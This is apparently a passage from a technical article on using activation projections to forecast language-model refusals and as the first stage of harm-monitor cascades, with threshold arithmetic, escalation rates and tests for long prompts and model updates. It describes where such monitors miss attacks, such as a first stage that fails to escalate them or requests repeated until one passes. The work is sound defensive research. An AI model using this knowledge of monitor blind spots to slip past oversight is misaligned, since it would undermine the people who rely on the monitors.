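The practice of choosing thresholds on data separate from the final test also applies to refusal forecasts, as does setting a flag rate on real traffic, which requires no labels. In harm monitoring, correct flags are so rare that the flag rate nearly equals the FPR. The two rates differ more for refusals, as they did for thresholds reset on unlabelled prompts.

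A projection can also be the first stage of a cascade that detects refusals. In the bell-curve example with a 2% refusal rate, a threshold of 1.645 selects 651 of 10,000 prompts. If the developer then generates replies to those 651 and runs an error-free refusal detector on them, this removes all 490 false alarms but still misses the 39 refusals that scored below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 1.0 raises the number of replies to 1,742 and cuts the missed refusals to 13. A second, upper threshold would only slightly reduce the number of replies here, since only 34 prompts score above 3.5.

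Other features of production monitors don't carry over to refusal forecasts, starting with what the monitors are trained to predict. Even an accurate probe trained on harm labels is no evidence that a projection can forecast refusals, because the two should give different results on harmful requests that the model would answer.

A projection score is fixed before the reply begins, whereas Anthropic's probe can detect when a conversation turns harmful after an innocent prompt. This difference matters for a refusal forecast only if something in the reply changes the outcome, as in models that reason at length before refusing or complying.

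The advice to let a random share of flagged prompts through doesn't suit a misuse monitor. Google DeepMind's researchers warn against random decisions there because an attacker can repeat a request until it passes. A monitor in shadow deployment can collect similar information without letting anything through, but only if another safeguard is protecting users.

### Tests for a first stage

A developer might still use a refusal projection as the first stage of a harm monitor, since it is already available. The most important test is its TPR on harmful prompts that the model answers, with the threshold set to give an escalation rate the developer can sustain. In a cascade that escalates only high scores, the second stage can't catch an attack that the first stage doesn't escalate. If the whole system must catch 90% of attacks and the second stage catches 95% of those it receives, the first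 stage has to escalate about 95% of all attacks.

This is difficult even for a monitor that ranks prompts well. If a monitor separated harmful from harmless prompts with the bell-curve example's AUROC of 0.961, a threshold that escalated 5.5% of harmless prompts would escalate 82% of harmful ones. Escalating 95% of harmful prompts would mean escalating about 20% of harmless ones, nearly four times the rate in Anthropic's system. A refusal projection would probably do worse on the harmful prompts that matter most, those the model answers. At a 1% FPR, the projection in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* caught 27% of the test requests that the model answered. That would rise to about 55% at a 5.5% FPR if scores followed bell curves of equal width.

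The projection also needs a test on long prompts and long conversations. It reads only the last token, so a harmful passage isn't diluted by averaging, but it depends on the model carrying the relevant information forward to that token. A developer can place the same request at the start, middle and end of long documents and compare the scores. The test also needs harmless versions of those documents, because the Gemini results show that a fix for missed attacks can produce false alarms. For a refusal forecast, the developer has to collect new labels for every version, since a model that refuses a short request may answer it inside a long document.

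If the last token carries too little information, changing the input may help. *Prompted to Discriminate* found that adding a request to classify the text improved probes' detection of malicious prompts on datasets they weren't trained on. Most of the gain in ranking came from the request's format and appeared even when the added text didn't mention malice, but naming the real criterion improved precision at low false positive rates. In a refusal forecaster, the added text would change what the model is about to do, so the developer would have to process the modified prompt separately from the user's original request and check that the new activations still predict the model's normal reply.

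A projection that passes these tests should also outperform simpler uses of the same compute. The developer can compare the cascade with escalating a random sample of the same size, using a text-based first stage, or running the second stage on everything. The developer can also check whether averaging the projection and the second-stage score beats the second stage alone, as it did for Anthropic's probe. A shadow deployment then shows the escalation rate on live traffic before any user is affected.

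*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) notes that an activation monitor depends on how a specific checkpoint represents its inputs, so the developer should repeat these tests after every model update. In a cascade, the developer should also recheck the second stage, because a first stage that has shifted will send it a different mix of prompts.
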